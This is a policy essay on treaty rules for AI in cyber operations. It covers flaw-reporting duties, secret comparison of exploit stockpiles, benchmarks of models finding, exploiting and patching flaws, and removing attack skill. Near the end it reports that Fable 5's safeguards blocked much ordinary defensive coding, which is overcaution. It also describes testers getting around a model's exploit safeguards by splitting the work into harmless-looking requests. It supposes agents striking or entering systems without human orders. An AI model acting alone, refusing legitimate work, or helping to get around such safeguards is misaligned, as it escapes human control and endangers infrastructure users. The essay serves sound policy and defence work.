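An AI agent that shuts down a hospital without orders breaks almost any version of these rules. The acts in the table are harder to judge, because a government could describe each of them as defensive. The table adds a ban on entering protected systems, which is stricter than the UN norm against damaging them.

| Act | Ban on damaging protected targets | Ban on entering protected targets | Ban on attacks without a human decision |
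|---|---|---|---|
| Planting access in a power grid for later use | Permitted until someone uses the access to cause harm | Forbidden | Permitted if a person orders it |
| Entering an adversary's network to gather warning | Permitted | Permitted unless the network is on the list | Permitted if a person orders it; otherwise unclear, since spying may not count as an attack |
| Disabling a criminal's server abroad | Permitted unless a protected service depends on the server | Permitted unless the server belongs to a protected system | Permitted if a person orders it, forbidden if an agent acts alone |
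| Automated defence that strikes back | Depends on what it damages | Depends on whose machine it enters | Forbidden, unless switching it on counts as the decision |

In February 2024, American agencies said that a Chinese state-sponsored group called Volt Typhoon had kept hidden access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. Dormant software doesn't impair any service, so a ban on damage would not apply until the software was used. Sisson's earlier essay divides dangerous uses of military AI into disruption and destruction, either intentional or accidental, and dormant software fits none of these categories. A ban on entry would make the operation a breach while the victim could still remove the software, but American forces would have to give up similar access to Chinese infrastructure. Under a rule requiring a human decision,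 an officer could approve planting the software and let an AI agent choose when to attack. Drafters would have to require a second human decision before the access caused any effect.

**Gathering warning.** The US military uses the phrase "defend forward" for stopping hostile cyber activity at its source, which can mean working inside foreign networks. Suppose an American AI agent enters a Chinese hacking unit's network to learn which companies the unit plans to attack. Only a rule that listed such units as protected would forbid this, and no government is likely to propose one. Entering a nuclear command system might provide the most valuable warning of all, but the agent could break something by accident, and the target could easily mistake spying for preparation to attack. If the human-decision rule covered only attacks, an agent could enter such a system on its own initiative as long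 as it only gathered information, so for nuclear systems the rule would have to cover entry too.

Suppose a ransomware gang rents a server in a third country and uses it to control the computers it has captured. Disabling the server would protect the gang's victims, but it would also mean attacking somebody else's machine without permission. A rule based on targets would normally allow this. But gangs rent space on shared machines or hijack other people's, so the same server might also run a clinic's appointment system. A person can check for this, or ask the host country's police to seize the machine, which removes the need for an attack. An AI agent acting alone might disable the server sooner and save several victims, but the rule requiring a human decision would still forbid it.

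The US Army's Project Griffin aims to develop agents to detect malicious activity on Army networks and respond to it autonomously. If such an agent only blocks connections and isolates machines, it stays within its owner's network and breaks none of the three rules. If it also tries to disable the computer that the attack came from, it may hit a hospital machine that the attacker has taken over. Under the UN norm, the defender could argue that the damage was unintentional. The defender could also claim that a human made the decision, because someone switched the system on months earlier, without knowing whom it would hit. Jiang describes how this could escalate if one country's automatic response looks like an attack to another country, which retaliates before anyone understands what happened. A rule that forbade any automatic effect outside the defender's own network would close both loopholes.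 The attacker's server would then keep running until someone decided what to do about it, but the defender's agents would still block it from the defender's network in the meantime.

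## The case for a duty to report flaws

A duty to report flaws would forbid governments to keep zero-days secret, which a ban on particular attacks would still allow. People could use any AI system to search for flaws, but anyone who found a new flaw would have to report it to those who can fix it. For example, an intelligence officer could ask a model to look for a missing length check, but he would break the rule if he kept the flaw secret for use in an operation.

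### What the finder does next

Benincasa's reasoning supports such a rule, though he does not discuss AI and expects more from domestic laws than from a treaty. A flaw in widely used software gives attackers a way in and endangers everyone who runs it. Its discovery helps defenders if the finder reports it and attackers if the finder keeps it secret. A state that reports a flaw gives up its own use of it and takes it away from everyone else, so Benincasa treats disclosure as the practical form of disarmament in this field.

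Under a duty to report flaws, nobody has to guess a user's purpose from a request or decide whether a hospital in Shanghai counts as a defender. But the duty would not stop every attack. The hackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2016 used a flaw that was already known, so reporting it again would have achieved nothing. A published patch can also help attackers find the flaw it fixes.

AI changes how much a state gives up by reporting a flaw. If other people's models will soon find the same flaw, as Anthropic argued when it shortened its disclosure deadlines, a secret zero-day won't stay useful for long, and its owner loses little by reporting it. But a state that can find flaws easily can also replace the ones it reports, so the software would become more secure while the state's ability to attack barely changed. Enough searching and repairing might eventually make new flaws scarce in some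 programs.

### The rules so far

Most existing rules cover companies and independent researchers. Governments largely decide for themselves what to do with the flaws they hold.

Under the voluntary UN norm of 2015, states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. Benincasa notes that the norm does not divide responsibility between states and companies, and that later UN talks produced no mechanism for implementing it. The Pall Mall code for states also refers to handling vulnerabilities, but it too is voluntary.

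The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose flaws that its own agencies find or buy. Officials from several agencies weigh the benefit of a patch against the flaw's value for intelligence work and other operations. The White House published the current rules in November 2017. In her interview with Help Net Security, Baloo cites the process as an example of the thinking that policy on AI models needs. But officials can still decide to keep a flaw secret, and outsiders learn little about their decisions.

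The Dutch government presumes in favour of disclosure, a policy known as "disclose, unless", with narrow exceptions for national security and law enforcement. Britain has an equities process overseen by its National Cyber Security Centre. All three countries let the government that holds the flaw make the final decision. If an agreement copied these policies, each party could continue its current practice and say that it complied.

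The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets firm reporting deadlines for manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to send an early warning, and 72 hours to send a detailed report, after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. These deadlines don't apply to a flaw that an AI system has found but nobody has exploited. They also don't apply to flaws that member states' agencies keep secret, because the EU has no authority over national intelligence services.

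Some countries use reporting to decide whether a search for flaws was lawful. Polish law exempts someone who enters a system without permission from punishment if she did so only to secure it, promptly tells the administrator, and harms no public or private interest. A court can easily check whether she sent a report, even though it may struggle to establish her purpose. An agreement could protect people whose AI agents find flaws in systems they had no permission to test, on the same conditions.

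That protection would need a competent authority to receive the reports. Belgium also protects researchers who follow a set procedure, but they need approval from the national cybersecurity centre before publishing. According to Benincasa, critics say that some reported flaws were not fixed and that researchers still faced threats of criminal action.

### When the government hears first

A reporting duty can help attackers if the reports reach them before a patch exists. China's rules, in force since September 2021, carry this risk. Companies that supply network products in China must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. Nobody may give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's supplier. The ministry can therefore know about a flaw weeks before the people who run the software do.

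The ministry has enforced its demand to be told of flaws promptly. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in much of the world's server software, and told the volunteers who maintained it, as coordinated disclosure calls for. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

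Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, found that the ministry shares reports with bodies including part of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service that hacks foreign networks. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rules were probably one reason Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the hackers could also have found or bought more flaws by other means, and nobody has publicly traced a particular attack to a company's compulsory report.

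Europeans have worried about a milder version of this problem. Benincasa describes an open letter in which senior figures from more than 50 organisations, including Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected to the planned Cyber Resilience Act. They feared it would create a constantly updated database of unpatched flaws that many public authorities could access. Anyone who broke into it would learn how to attack products across Europe. The Act covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, which limits the harm from a leak. A duty to report everything that AI systems find would add flaws that no attacker yet knew about.

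An agreement could reduce the danger by requiring that technical details go only to the maintainers at first. Governments would be told only that a flaw existed, and would receive the details once users could install a patch. China would have to change its rules, because a Chinese company could not obey both those rules and the agreement.

### Comparing stockpiles in secret

Governments may find it easiest to give up an exploit that a rival also holds. The rival could use it against them and has probably protected its own machines, so the exploit is less useful and more dangerous to keep than one nobody else has. But neither government can ask the other whether it holds a particular exploit without revealing the flaw.

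Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023), in *ExTRUST*, designed a way for states to find the exploits they share without showing one another the rest. It works in five steps:

1. Each state describes every flaw it holds in a standard form, giving the type of weakness, the affected product and the name of the faulty function. For the missing length check, the entry might read "copying without checking the size of the input", followed by the document reader's name and version and a function called read_title.
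2. Each state converts each description into a hash, a 256-bit number that anyone can calculate from the description but nobody can directly turn back into it. Two states that describe a flaw identically get the same hash.
3. The states jointly work out the length of the longest list. Everyone else adds random dummy entries to reach that length, which hides the size of the shorter stockpiles.
4. For each entry, a state supplies two random keys, one meaning "only you have this" and the other meaning "someone else has it too".
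5. The states' computers compare the lists and return one key for each entry.

The comparison relies on secure multi-party computation, a set of techniques that lets several computers calculate a result from encrypted inputs that none of them can read. The states learn no more than if they had given their lists to a perfectly trustworthy referee who announced only the answers. For each hash on a state's list, the computers return the "shared" key if the hash is also on at least one other state's list, and the "unique" key if it isn't. Every participant sees all the returned keys, but only the state that supplied a key knows whether it means "shared" or "unique".

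If three states take part and two of them have the missing length check on their lists, each of those two learns that another state has it, but not which one. The third learns nothing. With only two participants, a match identifies the other holder, and the state with the shorter list also learns the length of the longer one. The system sends nothing to the document reader's maintainers, so each government that gets a match still has to decide whether to report the flaw.

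An earlier prototype stored the hashes on a shared ledger, and every state kept a copy. Reinhold and colleagues found that a state could secretly hash plausible descriptions and check them against its own copy until it found a match. The final design prevents this because every comparison requires the other states to participate.

The comparison is fast enough that a small group of states could run it every week. The researchers used a test calculation of the right size to estimate that five states with up to 500 entries each would need about 31 minutes, and ten states would need 134. The largest lists in these estimates had 1,000 entries, but a state that uses AI to search for flaws could have many more.

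The cryptography protects an honest state's secrets even if all the other participants try to corrupt the calculation, but it cannot make a state submit an honest list. The simplest ways to cheat are to leave out the best exploits or to misspell a function's name so that an entry matches nothing. Honest states will also miss some matches, because two teams can describe the same flaw differently. Reinhold and colleagues accept missed matches to avoid false ones. A false match could persuade a state to give up an exploit that only it had, and states would soon stop taking part.

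A state could also use the system to spy by entering flaws it suspects a rival of holding, since each match would confirm a guess. It would need to describe each flaw exactly, but a good AI model could find thousands of real flaws to try. After a match, the state could protect its own networks without reporting the flaw and keep using the exploit against countries outside the arrangement.

A state could also cheat by entering a flaw for which it has no exploit, so that a rival thinks its own exploit for that flaw is no longer secret and gives it up. Reinhold and colleagues discuss this danger for their prototype, and the final design would not prevent it if the state had found the flaw independently. This is the least harmful way to cheat, because the rival may respond by reporting a real flaw to people who can repair it.

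ExTRUST therefore suits governments that already want to get rid of shared exploits. It leaves alone the exploits that only one state holds, which are the ones states value most. AI may make the system more useful, because states that run similar models on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws.

### More reports than maintainers can read

Someone has to read each vulnerability report, and that person is often a volunteer. In July 2026 the curl project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. According to the announcement, *curl summer of bliss* (2026), anyone who found a flaw had to wait until 3 August to report it, and the maintainers would ignore reports sent by email.

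Stenberg describes the result in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). Reports had been crowding out all other work on curl, and within days of the pause the maintainers felt relieved and went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. Before the pause, the programme that assigns public identifiers to vulnerabilities had told Stenberg that he could not simply ignore critical flaws, because its rules require members such as curl to respond to some of them within 72 hours. He replied that he could, and that a body higher up in the programme could assign an identifier in an emergency, but no emergency occurred.

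Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, though he said he would be surprised if they had. Other projects copied the pause. It shows how little power a reporting rule has over volunteers, since a treaty could hardly punish them for taking a holiday. One quiet month at a carefully examined project doesn't show that pauses are safe in general.

Disclosure deadlines make this worse. Anthropic's new limit for serious flaws is 30 days, and curl's pause lasted 33. Under a strict 30-day rule, the details of a flaw reported on the first day of the pause would have become public before the maintainers opened the report.

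An agreement could require whoever runs the AI system to do more of the work. Before reporting a flaw, they would have to confirm that it was real, check that nobody else had reported it, and prepare a tested patch. Maintainers would still need to review the patch, since models often produce incomplete ones. Companies that sell products built on free software could pay for that review.

Drafters would also have to decide when the duty begins. If it covered every candidate flaw a model produced, maintainers would receive tens of thousands of unchecked reports. If it began only after someone confirmed the flaw, an intelligence agency could keep promising candidates and avoid the duty by never formally confirming them. A fixed period for checking serious candidates would partly close that loophole, but it would require many skilled reviewers, and the backlog at Anthropic suggests that even a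 rich company doesn't have enough of them.

### Weaknesses without a quick patch

Fixing the missing length check takes a line or two of code. A weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, can take years to fix because everyone who relies on the flawed method has to replace it.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or website is authentic. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK after experts had reviewed the scheme for two years. The model worked with one researcher who did not specialize in this branch of cryptography, and the work took about 60 hours and $100,000. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's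 underlying mathematical structure that nobody had exploited before. For a small version of the scheme, the attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but remove much of what made HAWK attractive. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so coordinated disclosure worked well even without a patch.

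Confirming such a weakness can also take longer than finding it. The HAWK attack runs on a computer, so anyone can check that it recovers keys. Mythos Preview also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The model took about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence in the result. A post on a cryptography blog, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that a computer-checked proof can help, but experts often still have to confirm that it addresses the right statement. A reporting deadline of two or three days would often pass before the finder knew whether there was anything to report.

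In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The remedy is to move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

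That move will take years. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that American and British authorities had aimed for the start of 2031. After the discoveries, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare brought its deadline forward from 2029 to 2027, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. A rule that forced finders to publish after 30 or 90 days would give attackers the method long before many organisations had switched.

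The companies also had no vendor to tell, because nobody owns a mathematical method. They told a government whose National Security Agency also breaks into foreign networks. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the private discussions began in the summer, while the agency's public warning came on 2 December. A Chinese official could object to this for the same reason Americans object to China's rules. There is no public evidence that the agency exploited what it learned, and in its warning it told everyone to switch without revealing how an attack would work.

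The US government also wanted less discovery. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, and it is unclear whether every lab complied. The joint statement did not announce a pause, and the companies appear to be continuing their tests.

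The request not to look for certain flaws conflicts with the idea of permitting all discovery and regulating what follows. Whoever finds a flaw has to keep it secret until it is fixed. A quick patch may take only a few weeks, but if the fix takes years, a thief has years to steal the secret, and a government may reasonably prefer that nobody look for the flaw.

The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser opposes slowing the research. She supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She published this the day before the joint statement, which cites her. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on it.

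Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her view. But both have exceptionally strong models and a great deal of computing power, and VandeHei reports that the laboratories thought they could plausibly break encryption only with enough computing power. A pause might therefore delay discovery by most other groups if it also prevented theft, but it would do little to delay a rival with similar resources.

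Neither a pause nor a report protects messages that spies have already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. Patching the document reader prevents new attacks through the missing length check, but a bank that changes its encryption in 2027 cannot protect copies of its 2026 traffic. A government that learned of a weakness early could report it, wait for everyone to switch, and still read the messages it had already recorded.

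## Can an AI system be good at defence without being good at attack?

All four proposals regulate people, and an agreement would be easier to write if it could regulate the model instead. If developers could build a model that finds and repairs flaws well but exploits them badly, anyone could use it without having their identity checked or their purpose guessed. Zhuo and colleagues' plan to release repair agents while confining hacking agents to cyber ranges depends on a similar separation between repairing and exploiting. People who think defence and offence are a single skill expect the plan to fail. Researchers can test this by scoring the same system separately on finding, exploiting and patching flaws.

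### Separate scores for each skill

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 40 flaws in 25 real software systems. Organisations had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 for each flaw. Each flaw is used in three tasks, making 120 in all. In the first, the agent has to find a flaw without hints. In the other two, it receives the details of a particular flaw and has to exploit it in one task and patch it in the other.

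One flaw was in Lunary, a platform for AI developers. A customer could delete another customer's project because the software never checked who owned it. An agent exploited the flaw by logging in as one customer and deleting the other's project. An agent also patched it, by adding a condition to one line of code so that only the owner's organisation could delete a project. Both tasks were easy for an agent that knew about the flaw, as people who think attack and defence are a single skill would predict.

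The overall scores were less tidy. Each agent had up to three attempts at each task.

| Agent (2025) | Found | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
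| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

The first three agents are commercial coding tools, and they patched far more flaws than they exploited. But OpenAI's o3 model patched 90 per cent of the flaws when run in OpenAI's coding tool and only 35 per cent when run in the researchers' own agent, which gave it just a command line. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the coding tools' file-reading and editing functions helped with patches but not with exploits. Among the five custom agents, which all had the same tools, the best exploiter was also the best patcher. Much of the apparent gap between defence and attack therefore came from the software around the model, which a user can replace.

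Finding flaws was the hardest and most expensive task. OpenAI's tool with o3 used about $123 of model time on the finding tasks, $34 on the exploits and $45 on the patches. But BountyBench doesn't fully separate finding from exploiting, because an agent had to prove each discovery by writing an exploit that worked on the faulty version and failed on a repaired one.

EVMbench better separates finding flaws from exploiting them. It covers smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money, and contains 120 flaws from 40 code repositories. For the finding task, an agent only has to write an audit report, which another model compares with the known flaws. For the exploit task, it has to carry out the theft on a local copy of the Ethereum blockchain. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators tested 14 agent set-ups built on eight models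 and concluded that finding flaws was the main bottleneck, ahead of both repairing and exploiting them. If that holds more widely, an agreement that lets AI systems find flaws allows the step where attackers most need help.

In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered automated systems that searched open-source programs for flaws the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of these flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. To prove a discovery, a system had to supply an input that triggered the flaw, but it earned nothing for using that input to take over the machine. Engineers can evidently build a useful system for finding and fixing flaws without working on the later stages of an attack, although the contest did not measure how well these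 systems could attack.

All the models in these 2025 tests are now obsolete, and the patch scores probably overstated their ability. BountyBench accepted a patch if the software still passed its checks and one prepared exploit stopped working, so a repair that blocked only that exploit would pass. In 2026, Mierczuk and colleagues looked more closely at six difficult repairs, and few fully succeeded. When the security company Endor Labs tested Anthropic's Fable 5 on repairing vulnerable code, the model passed the functional tests in 59.8 per cent of cases but the security tests in only 19.0 per cent. Endor Labs sells security products, and Fable 5's safeguards, which blocked a lot of ordinary defensive coding, may have lowered the score. Even so, patching no longer looks like the skill AI systems mastered first.

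### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Models from 2026 find flaws far more often than models from 2025. The two groups differ most in what they can do with a flaw after finding it.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations, could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the details because more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so outsiders could check little of this. Two benchmarks by university researchers soon provided better evidence.

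One benchmark, ExploitBench, uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. It divides an exploit into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any command the attacker likes. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's runs every model could reach or trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview got as far as running its own commands, which it did on 21 of the 41. The second benchmark, ExploitGym, contained 898 flaws. With two hours for each, Mythos Preview exploited 157 in the intended way, compared with 15 for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

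The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in writing exploits, despite sceptics' accusations that Anthropic had exaggerated. The sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests without causing a catastrophe.

Later models allow a closer comparison. In a test that Anthropic calls OSS-Fuzz, a model gets about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, with no clues about the flaws. Making the program crash through a memory error counts as finding a flaw, and the top score requires taking control of what the program does next. In a second test, the model gets crashes from an old version of Firefox and must turn them into exploits. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 with those it published for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic ran all of these tests with the safeguards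 switched off.

| Model | Flaws found (OSS-Fuzz) | Full control (OSS-Fuzz) | Firefox exploits, 250 attempts | Full exploits in ExploitBench, 410 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 0 targets | 22 | 2 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 targets | 131 | 99 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 targets | 221 | 132 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 targets | 245 | 222 |

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the ability to find flaws and the ability to exploit them both improved. After that, only the ability to exploit them kept improving. Opus 5 finds flaws about as well as Mythos 5.1 but took full control of fewer than a quarter as many targets. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can offer a model that is first-rate at finding flaws without being first-rate at exploiting them.

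There are two reasons for caution. The three models that scored about 80 per cent may have found nearly everything the test allows, in which case it can no longer measure differences in their ability. Opus 5 is also weak at attack only in comparison with the Mythos models. It wrote a working Firefox exploit in more than half its attempts, though the test left out the browser's sandbox, which a real attacker would also have to escape. Anthropic has since released newer models, including the one described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

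### Breaking into a network

An attacker often needs no new exploit. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on this kind of attack using a cyber range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, which no model could do before April 2025.

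A month later, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system, and no model had finished it before. In February, the institute had estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend.

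Opus 5's weakness at writing exploits hardly showed in these tests. An early version finished The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts, and the institute judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, poorly secured networks. On a harder range with antivirus software on every machine, it got one step further than any earlier model, although it was less consistent than the Mythos models. Like real networks, the ranges contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so a patient intruder can make a lot of progress without developing new exploits. The ranges had no human defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms.

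An agreement that limited only exploit writing would still leave a model such as Opus 5 able to take over a badly run company network. But penetration testers want the same skill, because they have to find a reused password before they can get someone to change it.

### Removing the skill on purpose

Developers have tried to keep models from becoming good at attack, or to weaken the skill afterwards. In April 2026 Anthropic said that while training Claude Opus 4.7 it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning cyber capabilities in general, so it did not claim to have removed attack skill while keeping defensive skill. It also released the model with filters that block high-risk cyber requests, which suggests that it did not rely on training alone.

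Anthropic's attempt to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skills seems to have had a small effect. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1 per cent and its predecessor 73.8, even though the new model was much better at difficult programming. The score might have risen with programming skill if Anthropic had not intervened, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much. Maintainers also have to reproduce a flaw before repairing it, so whatever Anthropic removed was partly defensive. The company did not say how much defensive skill the model lost, or whether the reduction would survive further training.

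Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic left cyber training out of its next models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and that Opus 5's cyber performance rose anyway. Opus 5 found flaws in twice as many targets as Opus 4.8 and wrote 99 full exploits in ExploitBench, where Opus 4.8 wrote two. Anthropic attributes the improvement to general progress in the model. The UK institute took a similar view when GPT-5.5 matched the Mythos Preview results. According to The Decoder, it regards attack skill as a by-product of progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

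Leaving out the cyber training may still have limited the model's ability to write exploits. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability, on which Opus 5 scores 160.7 and Mythos 5 scores 159.5, a difference well within the margin of error. The two models also found flaws equally well, but one wrote 131 Firefox exploits and the other 221. Something specific to exploitation separates them, and training is an obvious candidate. Anthropic has not published a comparison in which only the cyber training differs, so the gap could also come from the models' size or design.

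A developer could go further and remove dangerous material from the text a model learns from. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues for starting this early, because a skill is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. The paper cites 2025 work by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered dangerous material, mainly about biological threats, out of the training text for a fairly small model. The model resisted attempts to train the knowledge back in ten times better than models with the best safeguards added after training. Filtering whole documents also removes harmless text, so newer methods remove only the dangerous passages.

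Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for computer security. A model that has never read how to make a pathogen more dangerous would have to discover it through experiments, but a model that has read a lot of ordinary code can work out what happens when a program copies too many characters into too small a space. Attackers can also find out about a missing length check from the same reports that maintainers use to learn how to add it. A developer might reasonably remove finished exploits and guides to escaping sandboxes while keeping bug reports and patches, but Opus 5's progress suggests that a model that programs well could reconstruct much of what was removed.

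"Unlearning" means training a finished model further so that it loses particular knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of these methods, finds that researchers consistently test only whether the model's answers have changed, while attacks on the same models show that the knowledge remains in their parameters. A model might fail to write an exploit when asked, then write one after somebody retrains it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can forbid this. Anyone with an open-weight model's files and some computing power can retrain it, so unlearning gives little protection where an agreement would need it most. The survey recommends testing each method against attackers who know exactly which one the developer used.

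### How a patch helps the attacker

Even a model that could write only patches would produce something useful to attackers. Anyone who compares the two versions of the document reader can see from the added line where the flaw is, and that it is triggered by a number too large for the old version to accept safely. When a company ships only compiled programs, the machine-readable form of software, specialists can still compare the two versions and work out roughly what changed.

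In 2008, David Brumley and his co-authors presented a system that automatically produced exploits from the patches for five Microsoft programs, in some cases within minutes. For most flaws, though, the work still took time and skill. The WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017 began 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant patch. The security firm Mandiant found in 2020 that 16 of 25 patched flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

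AI models have made it much faster to turn a published security fix into a working exploit. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. The models saw the changed code and the severity rating, but not the confidential bug report. One model, Mythos Preview, triggered its first flaw after about 12 minutes and 13 of the flaws within 40 minutes. It had one working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. If it had started when Mozilla published the fix behind the first exploit, that exploit would have been ready 18 days before users could get the Firefox version containing the fix.

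The same researchers repeated the test on 21 flaws in the core of Windows, for which the models had no source code. Mythos Preview used 18 of them to crash the system within six hours, for about $2,200. It then built eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average of about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. Under Microsoft's automatic patching service, a fix typically takes seven days to reach 90 per cent of an organisation's computers, and the service forces a restart only on day 11.

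These times were measured in a laboratory. The Firefox test used the engine alone, not the whole browser, and a real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The figures therefore measure how quickly an attacker could have an exploit ready, not how soon victims would be harmed.

An agreement might also use a difference that the tests show between models. Opus 4.8 could trigger 11 of the Firefox flaws and 15 of the Windows ones, not far behind Mythos Preview, but it produced only two Firefox exploits and none for Windows. Any good patch reviewer needs to understand a patch well enough to trigger the flaw, and that skill is already common. The ability to turn that understanding into control of a machine was rare in the spring of 2026. Keeping this rarer skill out of general use would give people extra time to install patches, but that time is running out.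 In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as strong as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to 12 months.

### What an agreement could demand of developers

An agreement could not sensibly require models that can defend but not attack, because no developer has shown that it can build a strong model of that kind. It could require developers to measure how much a model's defensive and offensive abilities differ. Before release, each developer would report separate scores for finding flaws, patching them, exploiting them and moving through a network, all measured with the safeguards off. An outside body such as the UK institute could run the tests. The patching tests would have to be stricter than BountyBench's, with several exploits for each flaw and some human review. Otherwise, developers would get credit for defensive skill that their models lack.

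If the parties set a maximum score for exploitation, it would soon become a limit on how well models can program. Opus 5 would exceed any limit based on Opus 4.8, although its developer did not train it on cyber tasks. The parties could instead have a high score trigger duties, such as keeping the model's weights secret and restricting who can use it to write exploits.

Developers could also promise not to train generally available models specifically to write exploits. Judging by Opus 5, this would probably make the models only slightly worse at finding flaws, and vetted penetration testers could still use a specialised model. The promise would slow the spread of attack skill but not stop it, and nobody yet knows how large the slowdown would be.

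An agreement could also restrict which requests a public model fulfils, regardless of what it is able to do. Anthropic lets anyone use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws but blocks such searches in compiled programs, because it considers them more common among attackers, who often lack the source code. This rule works for a company checking its own code. But it works poorly for open-source software, since attackers can read that code too, and it hinders a hospital that wants to examine a medical device whose maker keeps the source code secret.

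Attackers can also combine defensive answers. The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits for publicly known flaws out of Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that the firm never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, the testers divided the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as a fix and a test for it. Four of those sessions ended in an exploit, but only after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable's help. For these publicly known flaws, the restriction on writing exploits worked reasonably well even though the model answered the defensive questions.

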